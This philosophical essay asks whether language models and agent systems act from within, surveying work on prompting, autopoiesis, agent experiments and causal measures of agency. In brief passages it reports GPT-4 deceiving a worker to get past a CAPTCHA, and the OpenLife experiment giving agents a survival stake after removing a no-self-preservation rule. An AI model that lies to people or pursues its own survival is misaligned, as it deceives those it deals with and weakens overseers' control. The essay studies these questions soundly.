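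In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argued that an inner cause is not enough to make an action free. People sometimes call an effect free when its cause lies within the acting thing. A projectile in flight is free in this sense, and so is a clock that moves its own hands. Some philosophers had defended human freedom in the same way, arguing that a person's actions are caused by the person's own ideas and desires. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge". If past events produced those ideas and desires, those events are no longer in the person's power at the moment of acting. He thought this kind of freedom was no better than that of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

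The turnspit's mechanism turns the meat, but the cook wound it. Inner states can therefore drive a system without giving it activity in the source sense, if something outside fixed those states beforehand. Kant went further and held that even a being with no outside cause would be unfree if its own earlier states settled what it did, because nobody can change the past. He wanted the freedom that moral responsibility requires, and he could save it only by attributing it to the self as it exists outside time. In his view, people considered as natural beings are no freer than a turnspit. If activity in the source sense required the freedom Kant wanted, no study of brains or networks could find it, and we could not compare them in this respect.

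A usable standard therefore has to allow for outside and earlier causes. Aristotle's test suggests asking whether a system can begin a behaviour without a fresh push from outside, and whether it can hold back when something does push it. Some theories of agency require a version of this, that an agent be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Both abilities come in degrees. A thermostat has neither, while a cat that gets up from a nap to hunt and ignores its owner's call has both.

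### The argument from prompting

Sceptics can set out the case against chatbots in five steps:

1. A model computes only when something outside it supplies an input.
2. Its weights do not change while it works.
3. Its output therefore depends entirely on an input and on weights that both came from outside, apart from any random draw.
4. What depends entirely on things from outside does not begin in the system.
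5. So nothing begins in a model.

Premise 1 is true of a model on its own. The user's prompt starts the process, but by the end of a long reply most of the model's input can be text it wrote itself. If a user types a prompt of 20 tokens and the model replies with 300, the model processes 319 tokens on the last forward pass, 299 of which it produced.

Premise 2 is true of most current products, but it adds little to the argument. A bacterium's genes don't normally change while it swims towards sugar either, but the pattern of chemical tags on its receptors does. In a language model, the growing text and the activations play a comparable part. Changing weights also wouldn't be enough to make activity begin inside a system. A thermostat that adjusted its own setting every night would still switch only when the room got warmer or colder. However, if a model has fixed weights and no stored notes,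 nothing from one conversation can lead it to begin something in the next.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. That premise has the same appeal as Kant's turnspit example, but it would also rule out internal activity in people, since their genes, upbringing and present surroundings came from outside too. Anyone who uses it against networks has to explain why people are different. Two recent papers try to do this.

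### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) begins with a test that the Alignment Research Center, a safety group, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on an odd-jobs site for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had nudged it twice, but nobody had told it to say that. Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's own act.

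Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio holds that the robots decided nothing, since they were executing a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning and could not have refused. Even if the factory could make any object, someone would still have to press the button. An alarm clock doesn't start a sleeping person in the same way, because the person can hear it and stay in bed. Calderonio adds that an organism will act even without an external trigger, whereas an algorithm will do nothing until it gets one.

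If a programmer added a clause that made the system disregard instructions at random, Calderonio argues, the refusal would express the programmer's will. Refusing at random is indeed no more a form of self-control than always obeying. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that turns down a dangerous request, because its developers trained it to refuse rather than writing a rule for each refusal. The question then concerns the training rather than the button. Even so, a model on its own cannot hold back in Aristotle's sense, because every input makes it compute something, even if it only writes a refusal or ends its reply at once.

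The argument is weakest where it treats what started a process as explaining the rest of it. Calderonio holds the person who pressed the button responsible because nothing would have happened otherwise. A race also needs a starter's pistol, but the pistol doesn't explain who won. Likewise, the button explains why the factory made a car that day, but nothing about the makeshift part. Calderonio may still be right about responsibility, because people can be to blame for knowingly releasing something unpredictable. But being responsible for an act is different from doing it, as when an owner is responsible for a dog's bite.

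### Impelled or inclined

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026) uses language to distinguish activity that begins inside a system from activity forced on it. It draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's summary of Descartes, which says that a machine can be "impelled" to act but not "inclined", while human beings are often inclined but not impelled. The paper separates productivity, the ability to form endlessly many new sentences, from creativity, the use of that ability in ways that suit the situation but that no identifiable stimulus controls. A present-day follower of Descartes can use this distinction to keep Descartes's speech test. Chatbots give fitting replies to almost anything, but if the test was always about freedom from control by stimuli, fitting replies are not enough to pass it.

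The paper's evidence about people comes from Chomsky's 1959 review of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech by stimuli in the speaker's surroundings. Chomsky objected that nobody can say what the stimulus was until the speaker has spoken. Someone in front of a painting may mention its colours, its price or something unrelated, such as lunch. According to the paper, this difficulty disappears with a language model, because the stimulus is the input. It therefore classes even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as productive but unfree.

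This comparison holds people and models to different standards. A prompt is a stimulus only in a loose sense, and in that sense a waking person always has one too. If we know that a model has received a prompt, we know that it will produce some output, but not which one. To predict the reply, we would need to know which features of the prompt mattered and how the model's inner states responded to them. Chomsky raised the same difficulty about speakers.

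Researchers can calculate things about a model that they can't calculate about a speaker, because they can rerun only the model. But this difference may only reflect how little anyone can measure in a brain. The paper replies that it begs the question to assume that human speech has sufficient causes which science has yet to find. That is fair, but failing to find such causes doesn't show that there are none, and the paper concedes that science may one day explain ordinary speech. Its strongest point is that a model never starts a conversation on its own, as people do.

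### Brains, long tasks and timers

The neurons in a living brain keep firing during sleep and in a dark, silent room, so a sound or a touch alters activity that is already under way. A bare model computes only when it is given input. This is probably the most important difference between the two in where their activity comes from. The brain still isn't self-sufficient, since it needs oxygen and sugar and constantly receives signals from the rest of the body.

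The activity also has to affect what the system does next, as when someone lying awake remembers an unpaid bill and gets up to pay it. Constant activity alone is not enough, since a wound clock runs constantly and a programmer could keep a network running all night on blank inputs.

Agent systems come closer to this. When a developer tells one to find and fix a fault in a large program, it may work for hours. The developer doesn't specify which file the system opens at step 200 or which test it writes at step 300. Those depend on what it found earlier and the notes it kept. Many such systems can also stop without being told to, because the model determines when the task is finished.

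*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* holds that all these actions remain functions of a human goal, however long after the instruction they occur. It cites a catalogue of eighteen design patterns for agents, in all of which the agent serves people's goals. But this concerns who owns the goal, and an employee who spends a week on a manager's task also begins many things during that week.

An always-on agent can start tasks without a new instruction for each one. One way to build one is with a "heartbeat", a timer that prompts the agent at intervals to check for anything to do. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had this feature. Within days they had written more than 120,000 posts, some of them about forming unions and a new religion called Crustafarianism.

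The same paper discounts Moltbook because people had to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and because a timer, called the heartbeat, kept prompting them. The directions are a good reason to doubt that the topics began with the agents. The timer is a weaker reason because it carries almost no information, so it can explain when an agent posts but very little of what it posts. The timer is also external only if the boundary is drawn around the model. It is part of the wider agent system, just as a body clock is part of the person it wakes.

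### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents without giving them a goal. Each of six models ran three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the software immediately started the next cycle with that note and the full history. The agent could store and search memories and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply. It could not run code or act on the outside world.

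Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and others developed philosophical ideas about their own nature:

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
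| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project run, o3 studied how ants find routes by following scent. It proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad paths, worked out equations for it, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four faults in the code by tracing it in words. A Gemini agent predicted that its first act in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it read its stored self-description, then revised the experiment to predict kinds of action. An Opus agent began with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and then moved on to theories of consciousness. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after the session.

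Szeider also had all six models rate every run for signs of experience on a ten-point scale. Scores for the same run could range from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it, so they are little help in interpreting what the agents wrote about themselves.

Szeider calls the patterns spontaneous, but several features of the set-up count against that description. The loop restarted the model after every cycle whether or not it had anything to do, so no agent could stop. The opening prompt gave the agent no task and left it free to do what it wanted, but it also instructed the agent to be active, describing it as "designed for continuous exploration" and directing it to choose proactively what to explore. The operator's replies also steered some runs. When the Opus agent drew on Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned to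 scientific theories. The agent took its closing theme from a later remark that the operator was mortal.

All six models received the same prompt, which mentioned neither ants nor ancient ships, so the prompt cannot explain why they differed. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, and Opus turned to philosophy in all three of its runs, so the direction depended on the model. Some of this consistency may come from the settings, since Szeider had the models almost always choose the most probable token, which tends to make runs of the same model alike. Yet Grok 4, at the strictest setting, followed a different pattern each time. With only three runs per model and one prompt wording, it is hard to say how stable these tendencies are.

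Szeider thinks that training on human text explains the behaviour better than self-awareness does. That is plausible, but the tendencies can still be the model's contribution during the run, just as habits from a person's upbringing still shape what the person does. "Spontaneous" is therefore a partly accurate description of what the agents did, but not of why they acted at all. A stricter experiment would vary the prompt, keep the operator silent and let the agent shut down the loop.

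### What the argument proves

The argument from prompting correctly shows that no episode of computing begins inside a bare model, which can neither start one nor decline one. The same is true of a larger or more capable model. But the argument doesn't show that the prompt alone determines the reply, because the reply also depends on the weights.

It proves much less about an agent system. With a loop, a memory and a timer, such a system can begin new actions hours after its last instruction, and it can stop by itself if its designers allow it to. Somebody still built and started it, and its weights came from a training process it did not choose. Being started by someone else matters little, because no animal brought about its own beginning either. The weights are a more serious problem for the claim that the system has activity of its own, because the people who trained it shaped what it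 would tend to do.

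## Self-maintenance as a condition of agency

One tradition in biology and philosophy distinguishes organisms from machines by what they must do to keep existing, regardless of how they began. A bacterium falls apart if it stops repairing itself, while a language model that nobody uses stays unchanged. According to this tradition, that is why the bacterium has goals of its own and the model has none.

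The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the tradition's central term, *autopoiesis*, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic, or self-producing, system keeps making and assembling its own parts. Later authors, including Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, describe this feature as *organizational closure*. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, explain closure by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change in matter or energy, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint influences a process but stays the same while the process runs, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. A system has closure when its constraints depend on and help maintain one another.

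### Closure in a cell

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, follows the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr in tracing closure through a free-living cell:

1. Metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, including proteins and fats.
2. A new protein is a long chain that works only after it folds into the right shape. It folds properly only if the chemical conditions inside the cell are right. The same conditions let fats assemble into membranes.
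3. Proteins in the membrane keep those conditions steady by letting nutrients in and waste out.

Each step depends on the other two. The membrane proteins in step 3 come from step 1 and get their shape in step 2, while metabolism needs folded enzymes and a supply of nutrients. If the membrane proteins stopped working, conditions inside the cell would drift, new proteins would misfold, and the cell could no longer replace the membrane proteins. The cell must still take in food and energy constantly, so closure doesn't mean that it is sealed off.

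The cell can also fail to maintain itself, which the tradition calls *precariousness*. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) describes this as a tendency of the parts of a self-producing network to lead it towards dissolution, which the organisation of the whole counteracts. The tradition derives goals from this risk. Sugar keeps the cell going and poison destroys it, so sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) contrasts organisms, whose goal is their own continued existence, with knives, whose goal is not to maintain themselves.

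A candle flame seems to maintain itself too. Its heat melts wax, the wax climbs the wick, and burning the wax produces more heat. A hurricane keeps its shape for days on energy from warm water, while the air in it changes. Jaeger answers that flames and hurricanes only use up energy, whereas organisms use some of it to build structures that channel more energy. The flame doesn't make or repair its wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make the same distinction, but Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether systems like flames and hurricanes constrain themselves in some simpler way.

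A thermostat regulates temperature, but it is less like a cell than a flame is. Engineers chose what it measures, what it switches and which temperature counts as right. A room that gets too cold harms the people in it but not the thermostat.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned these ideas into a definition. They found that earlier definitions shared the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derived three conditions for agency from this idea.

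*Individuality* means that the system separates itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent can't depend on an observer in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, without end. This regress shows that some agents, though not necessarily all, must draw their own boundaries. Some researchers hold that agency always depends on an observer's frame of reference.

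*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't just undergo what happens to it. This is close to activity in the source sense. Barandiaran and colleagues warn against measuring it by what supplies the energy. The wind supplies most of the energy that carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding towards a target seems to be something it does.

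*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by norms that come from what it needs to keep itself going. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own parts and membrane, its metabolism determines which chemicals are good for it, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly do not restrict agency to living organisms.

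In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and find that a model fails the first because people build, run and maintain it. It is even hard to tell whether the individual would be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that a model also fails the condition of normativity, because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and because its developers chose the error measure used to train it. Whether training can still give a model goals of its own is a separate dispute. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its own answer when asked, but doesn't do so otherwise. That evidence is out of date, since they also report that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models. The case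 against normativity therefore has to depend on the lack of any risk to the model.

Interactional asymmetry is the one condition for agency that models only partly fail. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to an object that a prompt pushes down a slope along a fixed path, although the model partly reshapes the slope as it rolls because it also reads its own output. Memory, tools and planning strengthen this effect. They liken a system with these additions to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. They still deny that it is an agent, because it has no identity or norms of its own to guide what it does. Their verdict on such systems therefore depends on individuality and normativity, both of which they tie to self-maintenance.

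### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger reaches a stronger conclusion, that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, by contrasting organisms with algorithms in three respects.

The first is self-production. An organism's basic goal of staying alive comes from its own organisation, while an algorithm gets its goals from the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives.

The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell the two produce each other, because genes encode enzymes and the cell needs those enzymes to read and copy its genes. People can therefore store, erase and reload a program without harming it, which nobody can do with a cell.

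The third uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must work out what matters before they can solve any problem. Jaeger thinks algorithms face only small worlds.

The third difference is the least convincing for current AI. An agent system that reads websites and email also encounters incomplete or false information. Jaeger can reply that this information reaches the system in coded form, through an interface that people built. But eyes also convert light into nerve signals. Jaeger's answer is that an animal grows its own eyes, which makes the third difference depend on the first.

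The second difference is real but comes from how people have chosen to build computers. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production, and researchers have long known how to create self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change by simple rules. But Jaeger doubts that such a simulation would be alive, because the program doesn't make the computer it runs on. To overcome this, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals.

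### Testing for agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that self-maintenance isn't enough for agency. They even count the definition that Barandiaran and colleagues gave among those that are too permissive, because it ties agency to adaptive self-stabilisation. They separate four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Renews the constraints it depends on while taking in matter and energy | A flame, which persists without renewing its constraints |
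| Goal-directedness | Steers towards states that keep it viable | A machine whose goal came from its designer |
| Agency | Uses an anticipatory structure of its own to adjust how it deals with its surroundings | A thermostat, which corrects errors in a quantity that engineers chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, do or count as success | A system that only tunes settings within a fixed range |

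A system can meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, chemists have made tiny polymer compartments that grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson expect the compartments to show little or no anticipation.

In one proposed test for closure, researchers choose a behaviour to explain and decide provisionally where the system ends. They identify the constraints involved, map which parts make or repair which others, and record whatever comes from outside. Then they damage one constraint, check whether the behaviour changes as the map predicts, and see whether the system restores what it lost. They repeat the test with different boundaries and timescales to check that the result holds.

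One of the proposed measures concerns the parts that connect a signal to a response, which López-Díaz and Gershenson call interpreters:

index = sum of (*W* × *I* × *F*) ÷ sum of *W*

*W* is how much the part matters for keeping the system viable. *I* is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains the part, and 0 if something outside does. *F* is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and acting, and 0 otherwise.

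A thermostat's metal strip has *F* = 1 but *I* = 0, because a factory made it, so the thermostat scores 0. A bacterium makes both its receptors and the enzymes that put chemical tags on them, so it scores 1 on those parts. If the receptors had weight 3 and the enzymes weight 1, and experimenters had to supply the enzymes, the score would be (3 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75.

A chatbot would score 0 if the boundary enclosed only the running model, because its weights came from training, which happened outside that boundary. It would score higher if the boundary included the whole company that maintains the model. Repeating the test with different boundaries should show when the score depends on the choice of boundary.

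López-Díaz and Gershenson state what would count against their theory. If the polymer compartments scored as strong agents, the measures would be too permissive. If groups of living cells that reorganise after damage scored no better than fixed regulators, the measures would be too weak. And if disrupting a system's anticipatory structure did no specific harm to its adaptive behaviour, the claim that it acts by anticipation would fail. These are still predictions rather than results. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that current AI has no stake in its own survival and doesn't make its own interpreters, but they don't rule out future machines that do both.

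Such tests could show whether a system has closure. They couldn't show that goals require closure, because the theory assumes this from the start.

### Why should goals depend on survival?

In the podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger argues that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that doesn't have to work to keep existing. His argument explains how survival can be a goal without a designer, but not why every other goal must come from survival.

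If a drug freed a novelist from the need to eat and the fear of death, the novelist would presumably still want to finish the book, and a botched ending would still be a failure. A hunger striker pursues a goal by damaging the body that is supposed to be the source of all goals. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefit to relatives, and treats human suicide as a rare case that takes great effort because the drive to survive is so strong. That may be true, but even rare cases show that people can have goals that don't serve their survival.

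Barandiaran and Almendros have a better reply, which is that people also maintain an identity made up of habits that shape their later actions and are strengthened by them. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining an identity as a philosopher rather than a chemical balance. This accounts for the novelist and perhaps for the hunger striker.

However, the reply makes it harder to exclude machines. If habits can give a person goals beyond survival, defenders need to explain why habits in software couldn't do the same. A model with fixed weights forms no lasting habits while it runs, but an agent system that keeps rewriting its own instructions might. The defenders' best answer is probably that a human habit fades without practice and a text file doesn't. But someone could write software whose stored habits faded unless the system used them, and it isn't obvious that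 this alone would give the system goals.

### Would a self-sufficient machine qualify?

A robot that charged itself from solar panels and replaced its own worn parts would still maintain itself less fully than a cell does, because it would depend on factories for the parts. A robot that also made the parts, the chips and the tools for making them would come much closer, and Barandiaran and colleagues could accept it as an agent. Mossio and Bich concede that a non-biological system with closure would have goals, but they expect any system with closure to be biological or borderline biological. Jaeger also grants that people might one day build self-manufacturing hardware, but thinks it would need a radically different design from today's computers.

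These concessions show that the account doesn't exclude all machines by definition, but it could come to do so if biologists reclassified every machine that passed the test as alive. No discovery could then refute the claim that only living things have goals. Jaeger answers the complaint that the definitions settle the matter in advance by saying that concepts are tools, and that researchers need ones that show how organisms differ from machines. That justifies the definition for biology, but it doesn't show that a system without closure lacks goals in every sense that matters, such as the sense we need to predict what it will do.

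An experiment in Japan tried to give software a stake in its own survival. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents built on language models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for about twelve weeks. The agents had internet access, long-term memory and rewritable files describing their identities. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would count as dead.

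None of the agents earned enough to survive on a starting balance of $600, and the researchers then gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a collection of essays by an agent called sami. Another agent ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The email was the kind of misleading information that Jaeger thinks exists only in the large world of organisms.

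Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis for these agents. Running out of money didn't damage any part of an agent, as starvation damages a cell. "Death" was a rule that the researchers wrote and then suspended. The wish to survive also came partly from the researchers. They removed the original software's statement that each agent had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation, and they told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then became much more active without prompting, but the researchers had changed other things too and can't separate the causes.

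The agents were much better at solving problems that people gave them than at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. The biological tradition would predict this of systems with no real stake in surviving, but Masumori and colleagues also blame the agents' immature design and the phone checks and CAPTCHAs that block them online. The tradition would gain support if otherwise similar machines began to find such problems for themselves only once they had to maintain their own parts. It would lose support if machines without closure did so just as well, and also found new ways to sense and act in pursuit of goals that nobody had given them.

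Researchers could already test whether the budget matters the way hunger does. After the allowance removed the threat of death, the agents wrote less overall, but the share of messages they sent unprompted stayed high. The threat may therefore not have been driving them, though the system was changing in other ways at the time. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would show two groups of identical agents the same falling balance but secretly guarantee one group's survival. If both groups behaved alike until the money ran out, the agents would be responding to a number in their input and not to any real danger, whereas a cell without sugar weakens even if it receives no signal of the shortage.

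## Measuring whether an action is caused from within

So far, judging how much of an action comes from inside a system has meant deciding whether the system is most like a turnspit, a cat or a bacterium. Some researchers have tried to replace such comparisons with calculations and experiments.

### Tracing actions back through a small network

In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues calculated how much the inner states of simulated creatures contributed to their movements. Each creature, or "animat", sits at the bottom of a grid 35 units wide and 16 high. Blocks drift left or right as they fall, and the animat must move sideways to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain is a network of up to eight nodes, each on or off. Up to two are sensors, which switch on when a block is directly overhead. Two are motors, and up to four are hidden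 nodes that can hold information from one step to the next. The animat moves left if only motor M1 is on, right if only M2 is on, and otherwise stays still.

These networks did not come from gradient descent. The researchers bred them, starting each population with 100 random animats. Those that caught and avoided more of the right blocks left more copies, and the copies mutated at random. This went on for 30,000 generations, in 50 separate populations for each of three conditions:

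| Condition | Sensors | Catch blocks of width | Avoid blocks of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

Every animat needs some memory, because a single sensor reading doesn't show which way a block is drifting. Animats in the one-sensor and hard conditions need more, because they have to combine readings from several steps to tell the blocks apart.

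To find the cause of a motor's state, the researchers reasoned backwards from it. Suppose M2 is on. That makes some states of the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier more likely than they would otherwise be. For a single motor, causal strength is roughly

α = log₂(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀)

where *p*₁ is the probability of the earlier state given what the motor is doing, and *p*₀ is its probability without that information. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. The actual cause is the set of nodes whose state has the highest α. The two motors together can also have a cause of their own, if their joint state indicates more about the past than the two motors do separately.

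In the researchers' example, an animat moved right at step 15, so motor M1 was off and motor M2 was on. M1 was off because sensor S2 and hidden node D were both on at step 14. This cause has a strength of 1.415 bits, or a ratio of about 2.67. If the four possible combinations of S2 and D start out equally likely, knowing that M1 is off raises the probability that both were on from one in four to two in three. M2 was on because S2 was on while hidden nodes B and C were off. This cause has a strength of only 0.415 bits, or a ratio of 1.33, and would raise the probability of that combination from one in eight to one in six. The joint state of the motors has the same cause as M2's state and adds another 0.415 bits.

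Juel and colleagues divide the strength of each cause equally among its nodes. Hidden nodes therefore get half of the 1.415-bit cause and two-thirds of each 0.415-bit cause. That adds up to about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, so 56 per cent of this movement's direct causation came from inside.

The other sensor, S1, is connected to both motors but is not part of any of these causes. When the same animat moves right again at step 32, S1 contributes. A wiring diagram therefore can't show what caused a particular action, and the same action by the same system can have different causes at different times.

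A hidden node might only be storing what a sensor detected a moment earlier, so calling its contribution internal could be misleading. The researchers therefore took all the nodes involved at step 14, found what at step 13 had caused those nodes' states, and continued tracing causes backward for 15 steps, or until only sensors were left.

| Compared with the baseline | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
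| Inner share of direct causes | Higher | Similar |
| Inner share of the whole chain | Higher | No clear rise |
| Strength of hidden nodes along the chain | Higher | Higher |
| Length of the chain | Longer | Longer |

Greater demands on memory made the causal chains inside the animats longer and stronger, as the researchers had predicted. But the share of causes that were internal rose only in animats that had lost a sensor. In the hard task, the sensors and the hidden nodes both contributed more. The one-sensor results come from only the 11 populations that reached 80 per cent success, compared with 49 and 48 in the other conditions. Part of the rise may come from how the method counts causes. Four of the five nodes that can cause a one-sensor animat's movements are hidden, compared with four of six in the baseline, so the internal share would be higher even if causation were spread evenly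 over every node.

This method shows that activity in the causal sense can come in degrees and can vary from one action to the next. It also tells us something about activity in the source sense, by showing how soon a chain leads back to the sensors. It cannot show whose goals the movements serve, since the researchers decided which blocks the animats should catch. No one could apply it in full to a language model, because the number of possible states doubles with each added on-off node. Eight nodes have 256 possible states, while 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

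Giulio Tononi, one of Juel's co-authors, also devised integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses related mathematics. It measures *intrinsic* causal power, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes as what a physical system can do to itself. According to the theory, an ordinary computer as a whole has almost none, whatever program it runs. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that one has to analyse the computer's physical parts, such as its transistors. Each connects to only a few others, so the machine would probably break down into many tiny units, each with little causal power. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The theory doesn't require living tissue, though. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would qualify if its causal structure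 closely resembled a natural brain's.

By this standard the animats had no causal power of their own either, because they were programs running on ordinary computers. But switching a hidden node from on to off could still change which way an animat moved, which is enough for activity in the causal sense. Intrinsic causal power is a different property, and behaviour can't reveal it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three systems that compute the same function but have different amounts of intrinsic causal power. Someone who accepts the theory has a reason to deny that today's computers are conscious, but not that a network's inner states affect what it does.

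### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that doesn't require tracing every cause inside a system. They define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for what to do in each situation) if their actions affected the world differently. In an example from *Agency from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones passes the test if he would water his lawn less after switching to a grass that needs less water. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

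Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10 per cent chance that it is on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

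0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

An experimenter can now change either the cheese or the ice:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right | Chance of cheese if it tries to go left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that learns of either change and starts trying to go left is an agent by this definition. The change has to last for many trials so that the mouse has a chance to learn.

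The same method can separate the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter can make the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The mouse could instead be a network that developers train by rewarding it for reaching the cheese. The network learns to go right, and the developers then freeze its weights. If they move the cheese to the left and nothing in the network's input shows the change, it keeps going right. It would go left only if they trained it again. The system that adapts is therefore the training process together with the network it produces, not the finished network alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude this about most systems trained by reward, and they make the same point about a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat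 would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

A language model is a harder case, because its behaviour can change during a conversation while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a user tells an agent system that a program's "save" and "delete" commands have been swapped, and from then on the system uses "delete" to save files. Whether its policy has changed depends on what "policy" means. The command it uses for saving has changed, but its complete mapping from text to next token has not, since that mapping always included this response to this message. The same choice arises with people. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt once informed of a change, but someone could equally say that a person's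 brain was always disposed to react to the news in that way.

It would therefore be unfair to use the broad meaning of "policy" for models and the narrow one for people. Under the narrow meaning, a model with frozen weights could pass, but one successful swap would be weak evidence. The model would have to adapt to many different changes, including some it could discover only from the results of its own actions.

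### Is agency relative to a frame?

The results of this test also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When the experimenter includes all three, the test identifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. The test identifies the thermometer as the decision if the blueprint is left out, and as the goal if the correctness of the readings is left out.

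The number of agents identified can also depend on how detailed the analysis is. Some AI systems combine an "actor", which picks actions, with a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed analysis finds two agents, because the actor follows the critic's predictions while the critic aims to make them accurate. A coarser one finds a single agent pursuing reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They consider it a mistake, however, that the procedure assigns all decisions to one agent when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal.

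Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these, which they call a reference frame. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, treating adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that each one involves a choice:

| Condition | The choice it involves |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Whether a stick in someone's hand counts as part of the person |
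| Source of action | Which causal variables to include, as with the thermometer |
| Goal | Whether a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has 20 °C as its goal |
| Adaptation | Whether a fixed rule is adaptive because its output varies with the input, or not adaptive because the same input always gets the same output |

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

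If they are right, agency could still be real in the way that velocity is. A passenger on a train can be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once an experimenter has decided what counts as the mouse, its policy and its goal, only the mouse's behaviour can show whether it adapts.

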